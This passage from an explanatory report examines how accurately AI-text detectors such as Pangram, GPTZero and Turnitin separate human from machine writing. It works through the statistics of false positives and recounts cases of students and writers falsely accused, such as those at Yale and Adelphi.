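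Schnell adds that human writing has no single distribution. A schoolchild in an exam, a novelist on a fifteenth draft and a scientist writing carefully in a second language produce different kinds of text, so the total variation distance from machine text differs for each group. The table applies the formula to three groups, using invented values.

| How close the group's prose is to machine text | TV | Most machine text a detector can catch at a 1% false positive rate | Lowest possible false positive rate if it catches 90% |
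|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 0.95 | 96% | 0% |
| Nearer | 0.80 | 81% | 10% |
| Close | 0.50 | 51% | 40% |

A detector that catches 90% of machine text must falsely flag at least 40% of the texts by the group whose writing most resembles machine text. Better software can't lower that minimum unless it lets more machine text through or uses evidence from outside the text. Which group that is can change, though. If models adopt a richer vocabulary, their text may become less like plain writing and more like elaborate writing.

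Nobody can measure the total variation for real writers directly, but it must be at least a detector's detection rate minus its false positive rate.

### Four detectors under a strict limit

Jabarian and Imas, of the University of Chicago, tested three commercial detectors and OpenAI's old RoBERTa detector on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and an equal number from each of the four models. The middle columns of the table give the error rates at a threshold of 0.5. For the last column, they reset each threshold to keep the false positive rate at or near 0.5%. Each range covers the results for all four models.

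| Detector | Human passages flagged | Machine passages missed | Missed under the 0.5% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.1–0.4% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 100% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% | 0.8–23.0% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% | 99.7–99.9% |

Pangram missed less machine text under the cap because it had flagged no human passages at a threshold of 0.5, so the threshold could be loosened. Its results imply a total variation of about 0.99 between these human passages and each model's text. The limit therefore allows a nearly perfect detector for ordinary machine text in these genres.

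With false positives capped at 0.5% of human passages, GPTZero missed 100% of the machine text. About 14 human passages received its highest scores, so it could stay under the cap only by flagging nothing. With a cap of 1%, it missed between 0.2% and 2.9% of the machine text.

RoBERTa's 95% false positive rate is similar to its rate in Park and colleagues' study, and the same swap of the classifier's two outputs may explain it. If so, the detector flagged about 5% of human passages and missed more than 98% of machine ones. It would be useless against these models whether or not the outputs were swapped.

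Short machine texts were harder to detect. On passages under 50 words, GPTZero missed up to 20% of restaurant reviews and Pangram up to 7%, depending on the model. When Jabarian and Imas ran the machine passages through a commercial tool that rewrites them to sound human, GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%, depending on the model and genre, and Pangram missed at most 5%.

The sample is too small to confirm very low error rates. Even with no false positives among 1,992 passages, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 0.15%. The researchers set the capped thresholds on the same passages that they used to measure the misses, which makes the results look better than they should. More importantly for the vocabulary hypothesis, the passages include no student essays, and the results don't separate learners from native speakers. A low average false-positive rate for novelists, journalists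 and reviewers may not apply to someone with limited English.

### Expert human readers

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tested how well people can tell machine text from human writing. They used 300 articles, half written by people for American publications and half generated by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro. Five readers who often used language models for writing judged every article, and their majority verdict was wrong on only one, a machine article they took for human. Four readers without that experience judged 60 of the articles and did little better than guessing, catching 57% of the machine articles and wrongly flagging about 52% of the human ones.

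Inexperienced readers often took "fancy" or rare words as a sign of AI, the opposite of what the vocabulary hypothesis predicts. They also tended to attribute any neutral tone to a machine. The experts looked for particular words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also noticed that journalists keep repeating "says" while models use synonyms such as "notes" and "explains", so they could treat a repeated plain word as evidence of a human author. When the experts mistook human articles for AI, the articles often contained words like "delve".

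Individual experts were much less reliable than the group. One wrongly flagged 12% of the human articles. Another caught none of the 30 machine articles the researchers had disguised, although the group's majority vote caught them all. Among the automatic detectors, Pangram's better version caught 99.3% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the human ones, while GPTZero caught 85.3% and wrongly flagged 0.7%.

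The human articles were all professional work in American English, so the test can't show how the experts would judge a learner's essay. The experts knew that people make more grammatical errors than models do. That knowledge might help them recognize a learner's essay as human if it contains mistakes, but not if it is simple and correct.

### Detectors and models in 2026

Current detectors catch nearly all machine text written from a simple prompt. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026. The machine text came from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the 495 human passages came from 99 established writers.

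| Text | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Machine text missed, simple request | 0% | 1% | Under 1% |
| Machine text missed, imitating an author | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Scientific imitations missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

The detectors missed between 1% and 5% of the imitations of short-story writers, but far more of the imitations of scientists. This fits the idea that formal human prose resembles machine text. But Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human scientific passages, so for them the resemblance led to misses instead of false positives. Originality.ai's false positives were mostly in fiction, where it flagged 10% of human passages. Fiction isn't known for plain or standardized wording, so a limited vocabulary is an unlikely cause.

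*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 older human texts or on text from newer models. The human texts came from the public RAID benchmark, so the companies may have trained on them.

Detectors that rely on countable features of style did much worse. Pudasaini and colleagues tested two of their classifiers on texts from models released after the classifiers' training data. The one trained on PAN CLEF missed 23% of GPT-5.2's texts but under 1% of those by DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The one trained on COLING missed 3% of GPT-5.2's, 4% of DeepSeek's and 18% of Gemini's. But it also flagged 74% of the human texts in COLING itself (2,753 of 3,720), which makes its low miss rates less impressive.

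Outside such tests, false positives are easier to measure than misses, because researchers can test detectors on texts from before ChatGPT but can't be sure which recent texts are machine-made. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false positive rates for GPTZero and Pangram on old essays, but could not estimate their misses. The false positive rates were higher per applicant than per essay, because each applicant submits several essays, any of which might be flagged.

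Comparing detectors can at least show where misses are likely. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports GPTZero's results on 1,000 articles, 500 that Pangram had labeled AI and 500 that it had labeled human. GPTZero labeled 108 of the first group human, but only 10 of the second group AI. Either GPTZero missed many of the 108 or Pangram wrongly flagged them, and the comparison can't show which. A test that uses only human texts can't reveal misses, as The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* points out, because a program that labeled everything human would get a perfect score.

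Many real texts are partly human and partly machine-made, and Pangram and GPTZero can label these "mixed". Whether it is a mistake to label such a text human depends on the rules. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) examines peer reviews that people wrote and AI polished. Pangram labeled 74.7% of them human, and GPTZero 10.5%. Those labels would be misses under a complete ban on AI but correct under a rule that allows polishing. Under the more permissive rule, flagging the same reviews as AI would be a false positive.

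### Who bears the cost

Russell and colleagues tried Binoculars at two thresholds. The stricter one eliminated the detector's two false positives among 150 human articles but cut its detection rate from 67% to 40%. Suppose the same rates applied to 1,000 essays, 200 of them machine-written. The looser threshold would produce about 11 false positives and 67 misses, and the stricter one no false positives and 120 misses. The stricter threshold is the better choice if a false positive does more harm than about five misses, or about 20 if half of the essays were machine-written.

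The two errors harm different people. When a detector misses a machine-written essay, the student who submitted it benefits, while classmates who did their own work and anyone who later relies on the grade are each harmed a little, often without anyone noticing. A false positive harms one identifiable student who has done nothing wrong, which is a good reason for Jabarian and Imas's advice to set a conservative cap in education.

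A detector can meet a cap on its average false positive rate and still wrongly flag some students' work much more often. If all students submit the same number of honest essays, and the detector flags 10% of those by the tenth of students whose writing most resembles a machine's and none by the rest, its overall false positive rate is 1%, which meets a 1% cap.

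## People accused on the strength of a detector

A false positive does most of its harm when a teacher, editor or client treats it as proof. Records of several recent disputes describe the accused person's writing, but nobody involved showed which words or habits had caused the flag. Accusers who described the prose mostly complained that it was too polished. That complaint fits the evidence on formal writers better than it fits the vocabulary hypothesis.

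### A Yale exam with near-perfect grammar

In spring 2024 Thierry Rignol, a French entrepreneur, took a four-hour final exam for an executive MBA at the Yale School of Management. The exam was open-book, but the rules banned the internet and AI. A teaching assistant noticed that his answers ran to 30 pages, while almost all the others were under 20. His answers were also among the highest-scoring, according to Libertarian Guide's *No Preliminary Injunction for Yale MBA Student Suing Over Discipline*, which reprints parts of a federal judge's ruling.

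Geert Rouwenhorst, one of the course's professors, ran some of the answers through GPTZero, which rated them likely to be machine-written. Rignol's lawyers, Nesenoff & Miltenberg, quote his reasons in their complaint, *John Doe v. Yale University* (2025). He listed the elaborate formatting, the "near perfect punctuation and grammar", and a "substantial overlap" between at least one answer and ChatGPT's. He added that Rignol had done relatively poorly on the question where AI tools helped least.

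Yale asked several times for the Word file behind Rignol's submitted PDF. He didn't explain until his hearing in November that he had written the exam in Apple Pages. He sent the Pages file within an hour, but said he couldn't return for a second meeting that afternoon. The school's honor committee suspended him for a year for "not being forthcoming", and later gave him an F for breaking the exam rules. Poets&Quants for Execs' *Judge Denies Injunction in Yale EMBA Student's AI-Linked Suspension* reports that the committee concluded he had used AI, citing the similarity between his answers and ChatGPT's. His lawyers say the committee never made that finding.

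Rignol sued in February 2025. In May the judge refused to reinstate him while the case continued, because he hadn't shown that waiting would cause him irreparable harm. The ruling didn't decide whether he had cheated. In November she paused the exchange of evidence while she considered Yale's request to dismiss the suit, as Steele (2025) reports in *Yale Wins Discovery Pause In Student's AI Cheating Suit*. By August 2026 the suit had grown to 13 counts and was still far from trial, according to eDiscovery Today's *The Yale AI-Cheating Dispute That Turned into a Big Lawsuit* (2026).

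The suit, as quoted in the Yale Daily News, includes a claim of discrimination over his "non-native English speaker/writer status". His lawyers rely on the Stanford study of TOEFL essays, but a limited vocabulary is unlikely to explain why his exam was flagged. Rignol had finished school in Houston and earned two degrees from Rice University by 2012, and his exam stood out for being long, elaborate and correct. If his style did cause the flag, he seems more like the formal writers in Smirnov's tests.

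Neither side's evidence can show the cause. Rouwenhorst could also have run the other 71 exams through GPTZero and compared them with ChatGPT's answers. Some overlap with ChatGPT would be expected from students who had taken the same course and answered the same questions, and the comparison would have shown how unusual Rignol's was. But the committee's chair told Rignol that staff had run the detector on passages that had already "jumped out to human readers".

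Rignol ran GPTZero on published work by Yale's former president and members of the committee, and it rated some passages as certainly AI-generated, including some more than 30 years old. Those errors may have a different cause. The computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch mentions in NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) that the detector's model may have trained on published work, which it can't have done with a new exam answer. More relevantly, GPTZero gave one of the six suspect answers a 96% probability of being human when Rignol tested it himself.

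### An Adelphi essay with "too advanced" a vocabulary

In November 2024, Orion Newby, a first-semester student at Adelphi University, near New York City, submitted a history paper on Christianity and Islam. He has language and auditory processing disorders and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, according to Newsday. *Autistic Adelphi University Student Accused By Professor of Using AI to Cheat*, a report on LongIsland.com, describes him as autistic. He had worked on the paper with a tutor from the university's support program for students with such conditions.

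Turnitin rated the paper 100% AI-generated. Micah Oelze, who taught the course, said he didn't treat the score as conclusive. He told the university that the paper lacked Newby's voice, left out required details and referred to works he hadn't assigned. He also called it "too advanced" for a first-year student and, Newsday reports, objected that phrases such as "apostolic journeys" didn't reflect a first-year student's vocabulary.

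Oelze's complaint about vocabulary is the reverse of the hypothesis that detectors mistake human writing with a limited vocabulary for machine text. It resembles the reasoning of the inexperienced readers in Russell and colleagues' test, who took "fancy" words as a sign of AI. "Apostolic journeys" is an unsurprising phrase in a paper about early Christianity, especially one that a student has revised with a tutor.

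The two men disagree about whether Newby admitted using Grammarly, a writing tool with AI features. Newby says he mentioned only grammatical help from tutors. His mother said the tutors went through his essays "sentence by sentence". That kind of tutoring could have affected the score, since correcting learners' grammar raised the machine scores in Smirnov's experiment. Scoring Newby's drafts from before and after the tutoring might have shown whether it did, but neither side reported doing this.

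Adelphi's academic integrity officer ruled against Newby and ordered him to take a plagiarism workshop. A second offense could have led to suspension or expulsion. The same officer then denied his appeal. Newby sued, and Judge Randy Sue Marber decided the case, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, on January 28, 2026. She called the university's decisions "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. Among other things, she criticized the officer for failing to consider two other detectors that had labeled the paper human, and for judging an appeal against his own decision.

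CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that the court found Newby hadn't used AI. According to a summary by the law firm LCW, the court ruled more narrowly that the university's finding lacked a rational basis and that the university hadn't substantially followed its own procedures. On that reading, the judge cleared Newby without deciding what had caused Turnitin's score. Newby's family spent a six-figure sum on the case.

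### A ghostwriter and two other students

Sally McGraw, who has written nonfiction professionally for more than 20 years, told NPR that a prospective client had rejected her writing sample. The client wrote in an email that several detectors had flagged it as machine-generated. McGraw says she wrote every word. The client told NPR that she had chosen another writer for experience and fit, and that the detector results weren't the deciding factor. McGraw didn't pursue the matter because the job was small.

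A small vocabulary is unlikely to be why a detector flagged McGraw's sample, since she is an experienced writer. Callison-Burch lists other habits that can contribute to a flag, such as frequent em dashes, ideas in groups of three, sentences that open with "notably", and questions the writer immediately answers. He adds that detectors weigh patterns across a whole text, so one habit alone proves little. Nobody tested which habits, if any, mattered in McGraw's sample. She now avoids certain words and sometimes leaves out commas on purpose, hoping that inconsistency will look human.

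Haishan Yang, a Chinese PhD student, lost his case against the University of Minnesota, which had expelled him for alleged AI use on an exam. Four professors who had taught him compared his answers with two earlier samples of his writing and agreed that the exam wasn't in his voice, according to The Cheat Sheet's *Student Says He Was Expelled Over False Accusation of AI Use*. GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026) reports that GPTZero had also flagged the exam and that a state appeals court upheld the expulsion in February 2026. Unlike a detector score, the professors' comparison took account of Yang's usual style. But a student's style can also change because their English has improved or because an exam calls for more formal prose.

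One student's hearing at the University of Melbourne lasted about five minutes. The panel asked only whether the student could think of a reason "why you think your writing might have come up as AI generated", according to UMSU, the student union. Neither the panel nor the student could inspect the software. A staff member acknowledged during the hearing that the technology was unreliable, and the university dropped the allegation the following week.

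### What a flag proves

The evidence from a flag depends on the detector's error rates for writers like the accused, and on how common machine-written essays are. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 essays are machine-written and a detector catches 90 of them. The other 900 are human-written, so a false positive rate of 1% adds nine wrong flags. There are then 99 flags, of which nine, or 9%, are wrong. In general, if m is the machine-written share of essays, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate,

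$$\text{share of flags that are wrong} = \frac{f(1-m)}{f(1-m)+dm}$$

The table keeps m at 10% and d at 90% and uses three published false positive rates. The highest is the rate at which the commercial detector Plagramme flagged the TOEFL essays.

| False positive rate | Who measured it, and on what | Wrong flags | All flags | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.032% | Pangram, on learners' texts | 0.3 | 90.3 | 0.3% |
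| 1% | Turnitin, its general claim | 9 | 99 | 9% |
| 23.1% | Al Ali and colleagues, on 91 TOEFL essays | 208 | 298 | 70% |

The 23.1% comes from only 91 essays, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 33%. Across that range, roughly 61% to 77% of flags would still be wrong. That share would be lower if more students cheated. If 300 of the 1,000 essays were machine-written and the detector caught 270 of them, 37% of flags would be wrong at the 23.1% false positive rate, and less than 3% at Turnitin's.

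Surveys give a rough idea of a realistic value for m. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) cites a 2026 British survey in which 12% of undergraduates said they put AI-generated text straight into their work, up from 3% in 2024. But a student who does this once may not do it every time, and some who do it won't admit it.

A flag can also be stronger evidence against one student than against another in the same class. Suppose that learners submitted 200 of the 1,000 essays, that a tenth of each group's essays are machine-written, and that the detector's false positive rate is 23.1% for learners and 1% for everyone else. The detector will wrongly flag about 42 of the learners' essays and seven of the others. A flag is then wrong 70% of the time for learners and 9% of the time for everyone else, although the teacher sees the same label. A university that knows only the overall false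 positive rate, here 5.4%, would think the evidence against the learners is stronger than it is.

A score of 98% or 100% doesn't prove that AI wrote the text. Schnell notes that such a number may be a rescaled model score, a rank within some reference collection or an estimate of how much of the text looks AI-like. If Turnitin's 100% for Newby's paper was an estimate of how much looked AI-like, it measured how much of the paper the detector had flagged, not how likely the flag was to be right.

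Even a correct flag may not prove that someone broke a rule. A detector flagged an August 2026 op-ed by Zvezdelina Stankova, who teaches mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley. She says AI only edited it, according to The Next Web's *A Berkeley professor wrote about students cutting corners*. If so, the detector may have correctly detected machine editing in an argument that was her own. A newspaper or university has to decide separately whether its rules allow AI editing.

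### Why a second detector may add little

McGraw's client had results from several detectors. How much stronger that evidence is than a single result depends on whether the detectors make their mistakes independently. If the 298 flagged essays in the last row of the table went through a second detector with the same error rates, and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, it would flag 81 of the 90 machine essays and about 48 of the 208 human ones. The share of wrong flags would fall from 70% to 37%.

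If both detectors respond to the same features, the second will repeat many of the first one's mistakes. Suppose the second flags 80% of the human essays that the first wrongly flagged and 95% of the machine essays. About 66% of the essays flagged by both will still be human, only slightly less than with one detector. Real detectors do share mistakes, as the seven in the Stanford test did on some of the TOEFL essays.

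The same caution applies when a professor finds an essay suspiciously polished and a detector then flags it. The flag is more credible than one on an essay picked at random, because machine text is probably more common among essays that have already aroused suspicion. But if formal prose prompted both the professor's suspicion and the flag, the flag adds little evidence.

Results that favor the accused have similar limits. If a detector has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, a human text is 9.9 times as likely to pass as a machine text (0.99/0.10). With two independent detectors, a human text is about 98 times as likely to pass both. That is enough to cancel one flag, which is 90 times as likely for a machine text as for a human one (0.90/0.01). On those figures, Newby's two passes would have returned the odds to about where they were before Turnitin flagged his paper. The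 passes would be weaker evidence if the detectors tended to miss the same machine texts, or if an accused student tried many detectors and reported only the passes. Still, a university that counts one detector's flag as evidence has no good reason to ignore passes from two others.

### How many students report false accusations

In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, Chambers and Kelley cite a survey in which 10% of American teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers.

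Even a detector with a low error rate can produce a figure of 10%, because students submit many assignments. If a detector with a 1% false positive rate checked ten assignments each student had written without AI, and its mistakes were independent, about 9.6% of students would get at least one false flag. In practice, the mistakes probably affect the same writers repeatedly, so fewer students would be flagged, but each would be flagged more often. Teachers also don't act on every flag.

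The survey relies on what students say, and some who did use AI may have denied it. The figures also don't measure vocabulary or show how many of the accusations began with a detector. Detectors could contribute to the racial gap, since several that Stowe and colleagues tested were more likely to flag non-White learners of English. Teachers' own suspicions and differences in how often schools run detectors could also contribute.

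Suing over an accusation can make it more public. Judge Sarah Russell refused to let Rignol sue under a pseudonym, ruling that embarrassment alone didn't justify it. A University of Michigan student who sued over similar discipline can't sue anonymously either, according to Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026).

### How institutions have responded

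Some universities have switched detectors off. Vanderbilt disabled Turnitin's in August 2023, after calculating that a 1% false positive rate would mean about 750 wrong flags among the 75,000 papers it had checked the previous year. That estimate assumes every paper was human-written, but if a tenth were machine-written, the figure would still be 675. The estimate also leaves out the machine-written papers that the detector would have caught. Montclair State University in New Jersey advises its teachers not to use detectors.

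Teachers can use an outside detector even if their university hasn't enabled one. Yale had not enabled Turnitin's detector in its course software and told teachers that controlling AI writing through detection "is not feasible". Rouwenhorst used GPTZero anyway. Rignol's lawyers say university policy forbade this, but the passage they quote discourages detection without explicitly banning it.

A more common response is to allow detectors but forbid using a score as the only evidence. Turnitin itself advises this. Steptoe, a law firm that represents universities, recommends treating a flag as a lead to follow up with the student. Do, who runs an education-technology company, also wants universities to publish the false positive rate they assume and compare it with how many submissions and international students they have.

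Such a rule is easy to satisfy without learning much. Oelze had several reasons besides the Turnitin score, but his complaints about voice and vocabulary were judgments of style, much like the score itself. His points about missing details and unassigned sources were more useful, because they concerned the content and Newby could have answered them directly. Oelze later told Newby that professors were struggling to distinguish AI use from students who had "internalized the generic writing style" common online.

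Drafts and version histories are better evidence because they show how the writer worked. But they can also cause trouble. Rignol was suspended for how he responded to requests for a file. A university could avoid some of this by telling students before an assignment which records to keep and in which formats. Files aren't conclusive either. Two commenters on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026), both of whom work in computer security, warn that anyone competent can change the dates stored in a file.

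An oral check tests whether students understand what they submitted. Do recommends giving weight to a student's ability to talk through the argument, and some professors have moved exams back to pencil and paper. James Brusseau, a philosopher at Pace University, told Newsday that AI can now run oral exams and ask follow-up questions. These methods could also be biased. A learner may write English better than he speaks it, and a student like Newby, who has an auditory processing disorder, could do badly in a quick spoken exchange about an essay he wrote himself.

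The Adelphi ruling also adds a procedural requirement. LCW concludes from it that someone who took no part in the original decision should hear the appeal.

### The case for keeping detectors

Teachers who stop using detectors still have to decide which essays to question, and their own judgment may be worse than a detector's. In Russell and colleagues' test, inexperienced readers flagged human articles nearly as often as machine ones, so such a reader's suspicion is almost worthless as evidence. Frequent users of language models did far better, so detectors compare less favorably with teachers who know AI writing well.

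Jim Samuel, an AI researcher at Rutgers University, told Newsday that it is usually hard to say with enough certainty that someone used AI, but that letting students believe they can get top grades with it would be "very counterproductive". Newsday also cites a survey in which 73% of college professors had dealt with academic integrity cases involving AI.

The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice as many by February 2023, when its editor, Neil Clarke, temporarily closed submissions. He told NPR that he doesn't use detectors to screen manuscripts, but that some could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. He also thinks a suspicious submission "should end in rejection, not an accusation". Rejecting a writer without an accusation protects their reputation, but McGraw's experience shows that an honest writer can still lose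 work that way. The Authors Guild compares the climate around detectors to witch hunts, but accepts that undetected machine text also harms authors, because readers may lose trust in them.

The evidence for the newest detectors is also better than it was for those of 2023. If Pangram's claimed false-positive rate of 0.032% for learners is right, only about one flag in 300 would be wrong in the example above. The company measured that rate itself, but the outside tests by Jabarian and Imas and by Epoch AI found no false positives for Pangram, though they didn't use student essays. Do cites a study in which a detector flagged none of 160 genuine student assignments, though with a sample of that size the true rate could still be nearly 2%. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told NPR that its detector can make mistakes, especially on short texts.

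A detector can also be useful if it leads to better evidence. At Dartmouth College, the second-ranking official resigned after an inquiry into his undisclosed use of AI. *Il avait demandé à Claude si son texte trahissait l'IA* (Legouge, 2026) reports that investigators examined his publications and his conversations with Claude, which revealed far more than a detector score. He had asked Claude whether his text gave away the use of AI.

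How many false positives a school should tolerate depends partly on what happens after a flag. Brusseau argues that if a flagged student only has to redo the assignment under supervision, an honest student will do well and suffer little harm. At Adelphi, a second flag could have ended Newby's degree.
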